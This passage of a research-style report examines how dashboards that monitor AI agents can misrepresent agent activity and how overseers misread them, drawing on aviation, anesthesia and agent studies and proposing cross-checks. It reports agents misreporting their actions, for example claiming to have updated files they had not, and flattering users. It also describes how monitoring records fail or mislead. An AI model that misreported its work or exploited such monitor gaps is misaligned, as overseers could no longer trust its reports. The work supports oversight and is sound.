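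A rough calculation shows why the second step is essential. If the operator's 57 messages were scattered at random among the orchestrator's 554 tool calls, a change in activity at a random position would have a 68% chance (1 − (1 − 11/554)^57) of falling within five positions of at least one message. The same calculation for the eight compactions gives 15%. An overseer who saw the agent change course just after an operator's message would therefore have very weak evidence that the message was the reason.

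### Missing data drawn as zero

If a chart of actions per minute has no records for a given minute, zero is the correct value only if the agent was idle. If the recorder was down, the true number is unknown. *Where's My Data?* (Song and Szafir, 2018) reports that many commercial systems fill such gaps with zeros. Leaving the value out of a bar chart doesn't help, because a missing bar looks the same as a bar of height zero. If the tracing service fails while B runs its deletion script, the chart shows B doing nothing.

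This is partly why the 60-day incident in Wu's system lasted so long. Backups to an external drive were failing because the operating system blocked access to the drive. The operating system also blocked the programs Wu used to look for the fault, so they returned empty results, which Wu's system recorded as normal. Wu later changed the programs to record "denied" as a separate result.

Song and Szafir tested how filling gaps in data affects the way people read charts. They showed 303 people recruited online charts of tweets per minute over an hour, with up to 30% of the 60 values removed at random. They filled the gaps with zeros, with the average of the remaining values or with a straight line between neighboring points, and drew the filled values in seven styles. Some participants judged which half hour had more tweets on average, and others judged which had the larger rate of change,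 so guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of correct answers | Zeros | Average | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, higher average | 70.6% | 76.5% | 81.2% |
| Bar chart, higher average | 75.1% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Line graph, larger rate of change | 63.8% | 63.5% | 62.3% |

Zeros clearly hurt judgments of averages but made no significant difference to judgments of change on line graphs. In the first row, the correct answer includes the filled-in values. When Song and Szafir scored the same responses against only the real values, the gap narrowed, with zeros at 72.9% and straight lines at 80.7%.

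When people used line graphs to compare averages, they rated data quality lowest for graphs with visible gaps, at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for graphs that filled the gaps with estimates, shown with error bars and joined to the line. A designer who wanted a chart to look trustworthy would therefore have a reason to hide the gaps, even though people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the drawing styles.

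The advantage of filling gaps with straight lines may not carry over to agent monitoring. Song and Szafir removed values at random, so the neighboring points were a good guide to the missing ones. But recorders tend to fail for long stretches, perhaps because an agent has overloaded them. A straight line across such a stretch would show calm activity during the minutes an overseer most needs to see. The participants also knew that some values were guesses, but an overseer may not know this.

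Showing the uncertainty of an estimate can also change decisions. Song, Saket and Stasko (2020), in *Evaluating the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Data Exploration*, asked people to choose stocks for an imaginary portfolio when some of the data was missing. One group did not see the incomplete stocks, and the other saw estimates with error bars. Song, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, report that people who saw error bars were more likely to keep to their original plan, which made their decisions more consistent but not necessarily better.

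No published study seems to have tested any of these display effects on an agent dashboard. The closest is a small experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which eight people answered questions about two recorded agent runs, one shown in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the existing dashboard, and got 93% and 80% right, respectively, although a single score of 50% pulled down the existing dashboard's average. To answer the questions, people looked up facts such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. The experiment did not test whether they noticed missing records or an outdated status, or whether they mistook a coincidence for a cause.

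## How people read the picture they are given

An overseer can be wrong about an agent because the dashboard is wrong or because they misread an accurate one. A better dashboard fixes the first problem, while the second may call for training or a simpler layout. Most research on people who watch displays, including nearly all such research on AI agents, tests displays that are accurate or hard to check, and very little tests false ones.

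### Three levels of awareness

Researchers who study pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors often use the term situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An overseer of the payroll run who sees two attempts to post the status note has reached Level 1. One who understands that the second was an automatic retry has reached Level 2. One who expects sub-agent B to clean up next, because the orchestrator told it to, has reached Level 3.

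Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, list the ways awareness can fail at each level. The examples here apply their list to the payroll run:

| Level | Cause of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Data not available | The record of B's deletion script never arrives |
| | Data hard to detect | The timeout appears only in a collapsed row |
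| | Failure to monitor | The overseer is looking at A's page when B posts |
| | Misperception | The overseer expects success and reads "timed out" as "done" |
| | Memory failure | The overseer forgets that B had orders to clean up |
| 2. Comprehension | Poor mental model | The overseer doesn't know that B's software retries by itself |
| | Wrong mental model | The overseer thinks both sub-agents share one memory, so that B knows the salaries |
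| | Over-reliance on defaults | The overseer assumes that cleanup scripts delete only temporary files |
| 3. Projection | Poor mental model | The overseer can't tell what B will do after posting |
| | Over-projecting a trend | The overseer expects costs to keep rising slowly, just before the orchestrator starts ten more sub-agents |

The list has no entry for false data that was available and easy to see. Misperception doesn't fit, because *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, in the version researchers applied to anesthesia, defines it as perceiving data incorrectly when the display presented it correctly. If a dashboard wrongly lists the payroll read under B, an overseer who believes that B opened the file has read the display correctly. The nearest entry is "data not available", since the true record never reached the screen. But that entry also covers a blank screen, which,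 unlike a false record, gives people a reason to look elsewhere.

Charles Billings draws a more useful distinction, which he credits to Richard Pew, between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. It appears in his commentary in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (proceedings of a 1995 conference, edited by Garland and Endsley). Ideal awareness matches the real situation exactly, attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could get from the information available, and actual awareness is what a real person has. If actual awareness falls short of attainable awareness, Billings blames poor presentation or poor training. If attainable awareness falls short of the ideal, the system has not supplied the information in a useful form.

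If a dashboard misrepresents what an agent did, its readers can't judge the agent's behavior as accurately unless they can also open the raw record. Training them to read the dashboard better will not help.

### What incident reports can show

Jones and Endsley (1996) sorted incidents from NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system by level of situation awareness. Among pilots, 76% of situation awareness errors were failures to perceive needed information. This category includes cases where the system failed to supply the information, so the figure does not show that pilots mostly overlook things.

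Endsley and Rodgers give a finer breakdown for the 33 incidents that involved air traffic controllers, where 69% of errors were at Level 1 (perception), 19% at Level 2 and 12% at Level 3. The published percentages fit a total of 48 errors, 33 of them at Level 1. In 17 of those 33 perception errors, controllers failed to monitor something, usually because another task had distracted them. They forgot something in six, two involved misperception, and two involved data that was hard to detect. In the remaining six the data was not available, so looking harder at the screen would not have helped with at least one in eight of the 48 errors.

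Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, had two experts review 200 cases from a German incident reporting system. The experts found a situation awareness error in 81.5% of cases: 38.0% in perception, 31.5% in comprehension and 12.0% in projection. Comprehension errors made up a larger share of the errors than in aviation. The difference may come from the work itself, since a falling blood pressure can have many causes, or from how the experts judged the reports.

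Both studies depend on what people chose to report after something had gone wrong. Endsley and Rodgers warn that such reports are not a representative sample and often leave the cause unclear. Neither study shows how often a false display was responsible, because their categories don't separate false data from missing data.

### Freezing the screen

A more direct approach is to ask people what they know while they are working. Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), works like this:

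1. The participant works in a simulation.
2. At a moment they can't predict, the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks every screen.
3. The participant answers questions about the situation, such as where each aircraft is and which two are about to come too close.
4. The researcher compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation.

Endsley and Rodgers adapted this to real errors. They used 14 cases in which controllers in Atlanta had let aircraft get closer than the rules allow. A system called SATORI replayed the recorded radar picture together with the radio and telephone audio. Twenty experienced controllers each watched three scenarios from their own area of the center. Each scenario covered the ten minutes before an error, and the replay froze two minutes before the error and again when it happened. At each freeze, the controllers marked the aircraft they remembered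 on an empty map and answered questions about them. The researchers later dropped one scenario because of faulty data.

There were about 13 aircraft on average, and controllers reported 67% of them. For the aircraft they reported, they gave the right altitude (within 300 feet) 60% of the time, the right heading (within 15 degrees) 48% of the time and the right speed (within 10 knots) 28% of the time. They identified only 23% of the aircraft that had not yet finished carrying out an instruction. Performance fell quickly once there were more than about eight to ten aircraft.

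The controllers did much better at the most important task, identifying 86% of the pairs of aircraft that were too close or soon would be. This score did not fall as traffic grew, which suggests they let other details go to keep track of these pairs. But Endsley and Rodgers did not count false alarms, so naming too many pairs would not have lowered a controller's score. In eight of the 14 scenarios, at least one of the four controllers watching did not identify the conflict even as it happened.

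The radar picture was the one the original controllers had seen, and the scoring used the recorded computer data. The study therefore measures how much people take in from a presumably accurate display. It would not have detected an error in the radar data.

The controllers were also only watching, as overseers of agents usually are. Endsley and Rodgers compare their results with an earlier study in which trainees controlled simulated traffic themselves. The trainees got 73% of altitudes, 82% of headings and 53% of speeds right, despite having less experience. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different traffic and somewhat different methods, but it fits other evidence that people know less about a process when they only monitor it. The figure of eight to ten aircraft can't be taken as a limit on how many agents one person can watch. Nobody seems to have measured that limit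 with this method, and controllers have to keep aircraft five miles apart, which overseers of agents don't have to do.

### Checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people who used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The display listed the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

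In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Of the attempts that participants and the agent completed together, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten tuna recipe collections and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

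That display was mostly long and hard to check, but in one case it was false. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The correct information was in the same system, but the participant had no reason to look for it.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The study used different tasks for each design, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart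 makes this mistake easy because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full display and linked each item to the passages and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The number of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected can be worked out from the published averages:

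| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not reduce the number of wrong answers that people accepted. It made them more confident in those judgments and faster when they did recognize an error. With 12 participants, all of these results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the increase in confidence barely excludes it.

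Some of the new display's green check marks were false. The researchers placed the marks by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. This is the error described earlier, in which software presents an agent's claim as an observed fact. The researchers suspect that the false marks contributed to the extra confidence. The study can't confirm this, because it doesn't report separate results for answers with false check marks, and the original display contained the same false claims as text.

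### Checks that pass

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested a display that was true but incomplete. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

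In one task, for example, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

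Few people simply trusted the green result. The researchers followed each task through the stages of checking:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent's code had a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| They tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| They produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| They recognized the defect | 30 |
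| They fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They most often missed defects because they relied on generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't understand what it meant. So recording how much an overseer clicked, tested and asked would be a poor way to tell whether they had checked the right thing.

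An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people using a dashboard that is usually right would steadily become less suspicious of it, and so less likely to notice its errors.

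### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at failures outside the laboratory. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user did not expect. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported its actions, for instance by claiming to have updated a file when it had not. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress.

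These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport. In a check against human labels, nearly everything the language model flagged was a real description of a failure, but it missed about a third of such descriptions.

Mittal and colleagues then showed 73 experienced users descriptions of such failures. Users tended to expect the types of failure they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61 across 23 types). People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not but thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the same difference would appear even if it taught them nothing, because people who miss a failure don't know they experienced it.

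The participants were also poor at recalling failures without help. Of the 16 people who read about agents flattering their users, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked for an example. An organization that relies on its staff to report problems with agents would presumably get a similarly incomplete list.

No participant in this study used a display. Its results concern what agents told their users and what users believe they would notice, so it can't show how people respond to a dashboard that misrepresents what an agent did.

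### Believing a false instrument

The best evidence on displays that are false comes from aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other information. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid when it is wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right but failed to report a few events. Those students responded to 59% of the unreported events, while students with no aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students took that action about 65% of the time, even though they had other instruments they knew were accurate.

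*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a study of professional pilots in a flight simulator. During the flight, an automated message reported an engine fire, but no other instrument showed any sign of one. The pilots shut down the engine anyway. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. The crew of the Vincennes may similarly have remembered a descent that their instruments did not show.

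Shutting down the engine may have been reasonable, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, whereas ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board. The false memories are more worrying. An investigator who interviewed those pilots would have heard that several indications agreed, when there had been only one message. The same could happen after an incident with an agent, so it would be sensible to save what the dashboard displayed as well as ask the overseer what they saw.

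The aviation results may understate the problem for agent dashboards, because pilots' gauges get their data from separate sensors, whereas every panel of a dashboard may draw on the same faulty record. But many overseers have minutes or hours to check, unlike pilots with a fire warning, so the results may overstate the problem in that respect.

People may also trust a display because it looks realistic. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes this trust as misplaced and based on the belief that seeing is simple, accurate and complete. People tend to prefer detailed three-dimensional scenes even for tasks they do better with plain symbols. For example, a perspective view of ships at sea looks natural but makes it hard to judge how far apart they are.

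The equivalent for agents would be screenshots or a replay of the agent's browser. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study preferred these to text. However, Magentic-UI sometimes took a screenshot before the page had loaded, and the agent sometimes cited text further down the page than the screenshot showed. For the second study, the researchers had to capture the missing views by hand. An overseer looking at the original screenshot could have been wrong about what the agent had read, even though the image was real. No one has tested whether people trust such images more than a line of text.

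### Is "lost situation awareness" an explanation?

Some researchers object to the way people use situation awareness to explain accidents, because the reasoning is circular. Suppose an overseer fails to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files. Investigators conclude that the overseer had lost situation awareness, but their only evidence is that the overseer failed to stop the agent.

In *Situation Awareness*, Flach (1995) accepts "situation awareness" as a description of something worth studying but warns that using it as a cause gives a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". Billings also thought researchers should not use it to explain human error. Dekker (2015) goes further in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, calling a loss of situation awareness only a judgment made afterwards by people who know more than those involved did at the time.

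Endsley replied in a 2015 review that the criticisms rest on misunderstandings of the model, and that the research has produced results including better displays, automated systems and training. Another reply, *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), accepts that Dekker would be right if losing situation awareness meant only a fault inside one person's head. It instead treats awareness as spread across people and their tools, so the whole system loses it.

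The objection applies more strongly to some of the evidence than to the rest. Schulz and colleagues' experts looked for awareness errors in reports of incidents. They had no comparison group of uneventful operations, in which doctors may have missed just as much without consequences. The 81.5% figure therefore can't show how much these errors raise the risk of an incident. The same is true of Jones and Endsley's percentages.

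The freeze method avoids this circular reasoning because it measures what people know before anyone assesses their performance. Researchers can then test whether people who know less make more mistakes. Endsley and Rodgers did not test this directly, since the controllers they questioned had not made the original errors. They did find similarities between what these controllers missed and what had gone wrong, such as poor memory for call signs and confusion over which aircraft had received an instruction. A connection between knowing less and making mistakes is therefore plausible but not established.

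The objection is useful when investigating mistakes in agent monitoring. If a dashboard wrongly lists the payroll read under B and an overseer shuts B down, blaming lost situation awareness would lead to more training but leave the fault in the software that matches events to agents. Investigators should therefore establish what the screen displayed before asking what the overseer failed to notice.

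### Testing a false display directly

None of the agent studies compared people who saw a true display with people who saw a false one of the same run. An experiment could do this by varying what happened and what the dashboard shows independently. In the payroll run, it would need two versions that differ only in which sub-agent read the payroll file:

| | Dashboard lists the read under A | Dashboard lists the read under B |
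|---|---|---|
| A read the file | True display | False display |
| B read the file | False display | True display |

Each participant would see one of the four combinations, chosen at random. They would say which agent had read the file and how sure they were, then decide whether to let B continue. All four dashboards would have the same layout and number of events, so none would be harder to read than the others. Participants' answers will depend on the column if they believe the dashboard, and on the row if they check the underlying record.

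Participants would need access to that record, and the experiment should log whether they open it. Another version could vary the effort required to find it, from a single click to a ten-minute search. This would help separate the effect of a false display from the effect of one that is hard to check.

Freeze questions could help researchers tell errors in the dashboard from errors in reading it if they scored each answer twice, against the dashboard and against what the agents did. If the dashboard wrongly showed that agent B had read a file, an overseer who believed it would give an answer that matched the dashboard but not what B did. An overseer who misread an accurate dashboard would be wrong by both standards.

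Each person should probably see only one false display. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that people become more careful after an obvious failure, so someone who had noticed one error in the dashboard would look for others. The experiment would therefore need many more participants than the Magentic-UI studies, which had 12 each. It would need about 150 people with a true display and 150 with a false one to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in correct answers from 75% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level.

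## Checks that separate artifacts from behavior

An overseer who sees something strange on a dashboard has to work out whether the agent did it or the monitoring system produced it. Several checks can help, most of which come from radar, accident investigation or software engineering. Nobody seems to have measured how well they work together on agent dashboards.

### What a second record is worth

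Suppose a team has learned that 20% of a certain kind of anomaly, such as an agent apparently opening a file outside its task, are real and the other 80% are artifacts. The team looks up each anomaly in a second record, made independently by the operating system. That record shows the event in 95% of real cases. It also seems to show it in 5% of artifacts, perhaps because another program opened the same file. For 100 anomalies, the result is:

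| | Real | Artifact | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second record confirms the event | 19 | 4 | 83% |
| Second record doesn't confirm it | 1 | 76 | 1% |

Confirmation raises the chance that the event is real from 20% to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) = 83%.

Now suppose the second record is another panel that draws on the same log. It repeats the log's mistakes, so it confirms 95% of the artifacts as well as 95% of the real cases. That makes 19 real cases among 95 confirmed ones, or 20%. The share was also 20% before the check, so the overseer learns nothing from the panels' agreement.

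Records can also be partly independent. If the second record confirmed 40% of artifacts, confirmation would raise the chance that an anomaly is real from 20% to only 37%. The chance also depends on the starting share of real anomalies. If that share were 5% instead of 20%, confirmation by the fully independent record would leave the chance at 50%.

These rates are invented. A team would have to measure its own, which is one use for the scripted runs described below.

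### Eight checks

| Check | Procedure | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two records | Match important events in the agent's log with a record made outside the agent | Hidden script actions, invented events, events under the wrong agent | Events that neither recorder covers | A second recorder and a program to match the records |
| Balance the counts | Check that every start has an end and every child span has a parent | Lost records, broken links | Swapped agents, events that left no record at all | Very little |
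| Replay scripted runs | Send known events through the whole system and compare the screen with the script | Errors at any step, including display | Faults that the script doesn't trigger | Engineering time after every software change |
| Link claims to sources | Let the overseer open the record behind each displayed statement | Inventions, agents' claims shown as facts | Omissions | Storage and reading time |
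| Show coverage, age and uncertainty | Display how much of the expected data arrived, when it arrived and the margin of error | Outages, stale statuses, false precision | Sources that nobody knew to expect | Screen space |
| Relabel a random sample | Have people label randomly chosen runs without seeing the judge's labels | The judge's false alarms and misses | Very rare behavior, errors in the record itself | Hours of skilled reading |
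| Save what the overseer saw | Store the displayed data whenever someone makes a decision | Mistaken memories of the screen | Nothing until after the decision | Storage, privacy |
| Freeze the screen | In an exercise, blank the display without warning and ask what the agents are doing | Misreadings and false beliefs | Mistakes that the questions don't cover | Overseers' time |

### Comparing and counting records

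Comparing an agent's log with an outside record shows which events appear in both and which appear in only one. An event found only in the agent's log may not have happened, or the outside recorder may have missed it. An event found only in the outside record may come from a script or from an unrelated program on the same machine.

Recording an agent from outside need not slow it down much. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference in running time with and without AgentSpy, their system-level recorder, though it requires setting up a virtual machine. A more detailed log from the agent itself is not a good substitute. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey of 90 studies that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

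Comparing the number of start and end records takes less work but catches fewer problems. A start record without an end record means that the action hung, the program crashed or the end record was lost. If both records are missing, the counts still match. Numbering each agent's records reveals most of these losses, because a jump from 5 to 7 shows that record 6 is missing. But B's deletion script is the last event of the payroll run, so losing its records would leave no jump. To detect that loss, B's software would have to send a closing message with the number of records it wrote.

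The AI provider's bill offers another useful total, because the provider counts tokens separately from the monitoring system. A bill for far more tokens than the traces contain suggests unlogged work, provided both totals use the same definition. Pilditch and colleagues give almost 13 million tokens for the AI research run described earlier, but their breakdown of its "new work" adds up to 14.5 million. The two figures presumably use different definitions, since "new work" counts input as well as output.

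### Scripted runs with known answers

In a scripted run, a program plays back events that the testers wrote, so they know exactly what the screen should show. According to Dutchyshyn (2005), in *Implementing the JBMC2 Roadmap*, the US military office responsible for a shared picture of the air planned to test its combat systems this way, using "known scripts" and expected outputs.

The payroll run would make a reasonable first script. A small program can send its seven events through the system without calling an AI model, so the test costs almost nothing to repeat. The testers can then add one fault at a time:

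- stop the tracing service during event 7
- set B's clock 40 seconds slow
- give both sub-agents the same name
- restart B halfway through

The dashboard passes if it shows the true events or clearly marks what it doesn't know.

Detecting rare errors takes many replays. If the system attributes one event in 1,000 to the wrong agent, 100 replays of a seven-event script have about a 50% chance of showing no error. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes almost 430 replays. A script also can't reveal a fault that occurs only under heavy load or with an action its authors didn't think of, so teams should occasionally run real agents on tasks with known results.

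Scripted events work best as a test when they look like live ones, but the resemblance is also dangerous because people can mistake the test for real activity. After the false attack warning of 1979, NORAD moved its testing to a separate facility. A team that monitors AI agents could similarly run its scripted events through a separate copy of the monitoring system.

### An answer that no agent wrote

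Source links can reveal that a recorded event never happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs, the AI provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

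The collection's human annotators attributed four of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one that browsed the web. A simple text search found the pattern. If every "final answer" on the display had to link to the agent's message that contained it, these 25 would have had no message to link to.

This is one of the few measured artifacts in agent records, but the rate of 25 in 58 does not hold for all agent systems. The same search found no such crashes in the collection's other 126 runs, which used a different agent system.

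### Relabeling, saving and freezing

A team that checks only the runs its judge flagged can find false alarms but not misses, so it also needs to check a random sample of unflagged runs. In the earlier example, the judge left 9,654 of 10,000 runs unflagged. If people read 200 of those and found nothing wrong, up to 1.5% of the unflagged runs (at 95% confidence), or about 145, could still contain misbehavior. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 and find nothing wrong.

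Relabeling tests the judge, not the record, so for a few runs in each sample the readers should also check the outside record.

Saving the screen matters most after an incident. Investigators of the Vincennes incident could not extract data from the ship's display system, and the pilots in the false engine fire experiment remembered warnings that had never appeared. The logs alone are not enough, because later software may display them differently. The saved copy should include the displayed values, the software version and which panels were open.

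Freeze questions work best during scripted runs, where the testers know what each agent did and can score every answer against both the script and the screen.

### Transect as a worked design

Transect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for reading long runs, combines several of these checks. It analyzes finished runs, so it can't help an overseer stop an agent, but much of its design would carry over to a live dashboard. The user first writes a description of the task and defines the categories of activity to look for. Pilditch and colleagues describe five steps after that:

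1. Transect converts the records to a common format and numbers the model's outputs as turns.
2. The user selects which attempts at the task to analyze. If the user doesn't choose, Transect takes the earliest successful attempt when there is one, which could make the agent look more capable than it is.
3. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as operator messages, token counts and context compactions. Judged scanners ask language models to label what the agent was doing.
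4. Transect stores the results in tables and keeps the information behind the judges' labels.
5. It draws a timeline on which a reviewer can follow any label or event back to its source turn.

Pilditch and colleagues tested the design on the AI research run, which had almost 13 million tokens, 79 sub-agent deployments and eight compactions. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agent. It read each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs five times, along with up to three outputs on either side, and each time chose one of ten research activities or "Other". The timeline shows the most common label for each output, with a gray strip underneath that gets darker the more the readings differ. Five readings make ten pairs, so if four readings produced "Debugging" and one produced "Reflecting", four of the ten pairs differ.

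All five readings matched for 474 of the 580 outputs (82%). The judge was fairly consistent, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that "neither repeated-call stability nor cross-model agreement establishes correctness." If the judge misapplies a category, it can give the same wrong label in all five readings. Checking whether the labels are right requires comparing them with labels from an independent source, usually human experts.

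Transect treats very high agreement as a possible problem. Its report shows a warning if repeated readings agree, on average, less than 80% or more than 95% of the time. A user can then replace the category names with neutral codes, keep the definitions and run the judge again. If many labels change, the judge may have been relying on the names.

The judge labeled only two of the 580 outputs as "Hypothesising". The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, but the labels could also have missed them. Each output received only one main label, so hypotheses mentioned in passing would not count. The labels also cover only the orchestrator, while sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behavior was absent.

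A separate analysis of shared files found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written. It lists the purpose as unclear for 558 of them (61%) instead of including guesses, which makes the gaps in the analysis easier to see. The records also can't show whether the second session used what it read.

The strongest check in the case study used records that had no connection to the agent, its log or the judge. Pilditch and colleagues searched three public registries for the references in the agent's paper and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 for a human-written paper on the same problem. A missing entry doesn't prove that a reference is false.

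The source links also let reviewers test explanations, such as the idea that the operator's messages changed the agent's course. The number of messages near a phase change doesn't support that idea. A new phase of work began within three tool calls of 18 of the operator's 57 messages (32%). If the changes between the timeline's 129 phases were scattered at random among the orchestrator's 554 tool calls, a new phase would begin within three calls of any given point about 55% of the time. Phases are not really scattered at random, so the 55% is only a rough baseline.

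Pilditch and colleagues did not test whether reviewers who use Transect miss fewer problems or save time.

### Measures of a good air picture

Air defense has standard measures for the quality of a whole display. The Joint SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight attributes of the picture that US forces share. Five of them translate fairly directly to agents:

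| Measure | The air picture is perfect when | Version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every object has a track | Agents shown ÷ agents running |
| Clarity | No object has two tracks, and no track lacks an object | Entries per agent shown, and the share of entries that match no agent |
| Continuity | An object's track number never changes | Identifier changes per hour, and the longest time each agent keeps one identifier |
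| Identity correctness | Every tracked object has the right identity | Agents with the right name and role ÷ agents shown |
| Commonality | All participants hold the same tracks, positions and identities | Entries that match on every dashboard ÷ entries on any dashboard |

Dutchyshyn calls the fourth measure "ID accuracy". The other three cover how accurate position and speed are, how many objects have any identity, and whether an object has conflicting identities.

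Suppose the payroll dashboard omits sub-agent A and lists B twice under different names. It shows three entries for three agents, so the total is correct, but completeness is 2/3, or 67%, and the dashboard averages 3/2 = 1.5 entries per agent shown. If an agent left over from a test also appeared, one of the four entries would match no agent in the run.

When the task force averages over time, it gives busy periods more weight. Suppose one agent runs for nine hours and the dashboard shows it correctly, but in the tenth hour 20 agents run and the dashboard shows only ten. A plain average of the hourly scores gives 95% completeness. Counting agent-hours gives (9 + 10) / (9 + 20), or 66%, which better reflects how the dashboard performs when there is a lot to oversee.

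The names of the measures can mislead because their definitions vary. Under the official definition, continuity measures how well an object keeps the same track number. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) defines it as the share of an object's flight during which it has any track, which is much closer to completeness. Under that second definition, an agent could score 100% even if a dashboard split its history into ten pieces.

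Splitting can even improve some scores. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) describes measures that score a broken drone track by whichever piece is closest to the drone at each moment. More pieces mean more chances of a close match, so repairing the track makes the scores worse. The paper therefore also reports the accuracy of the single track a user would receive.

The air picture measures also have gaps when applied to agents. Because they count agents rather than actions, a dashboard can omit event 7 and still score perfectly. Applying the completeness formula to events instead would give 6/7, or 86%. If a dashboard swaps A and B from the start, their identifiers never change, so continuity stays perfect and only identity correctness reveals the error. For a swap partway through a run, the trajectory metric described earlier gives a fuller score.

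The task force measures the data in a system's central store that could be displayed. For agent dashboards, it would be better to measure the finished screen, since errors such as drawing missing data as zero arise after data leaves the store. Commonality, or agreement between pictures, also needs care because pictures can agree and all be wrong. In 1979, NORAD and two other command posts saw the same false attack.

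Most of these measures require ground truth, which scripted runs provide. For live operations, the task force suggests estimating the measures by comparing participants' pictures with one another or by checking whether each picture is consistent over time.

### Testing the stated uncertainty

The margin of error shown on a dashboard can itself be wrong. Radar engineers can test for this without ground truth by using d² from the gate formula, which measures how far a detection fell from the tracker's prediction in units of expected error. In this test, d² is called the normalized innovation squared. If the tracker's uncertainty estimate is correct, d² should average about the number of quantities measured, which is 2 for a position on a flat map.

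With 100 independent detections, the average should fall between 1.63 and 2.41 in 95% of cases. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains that an average above that range means the tracker is overconfident, because it understates its errors. An average below the range means it overstates them.

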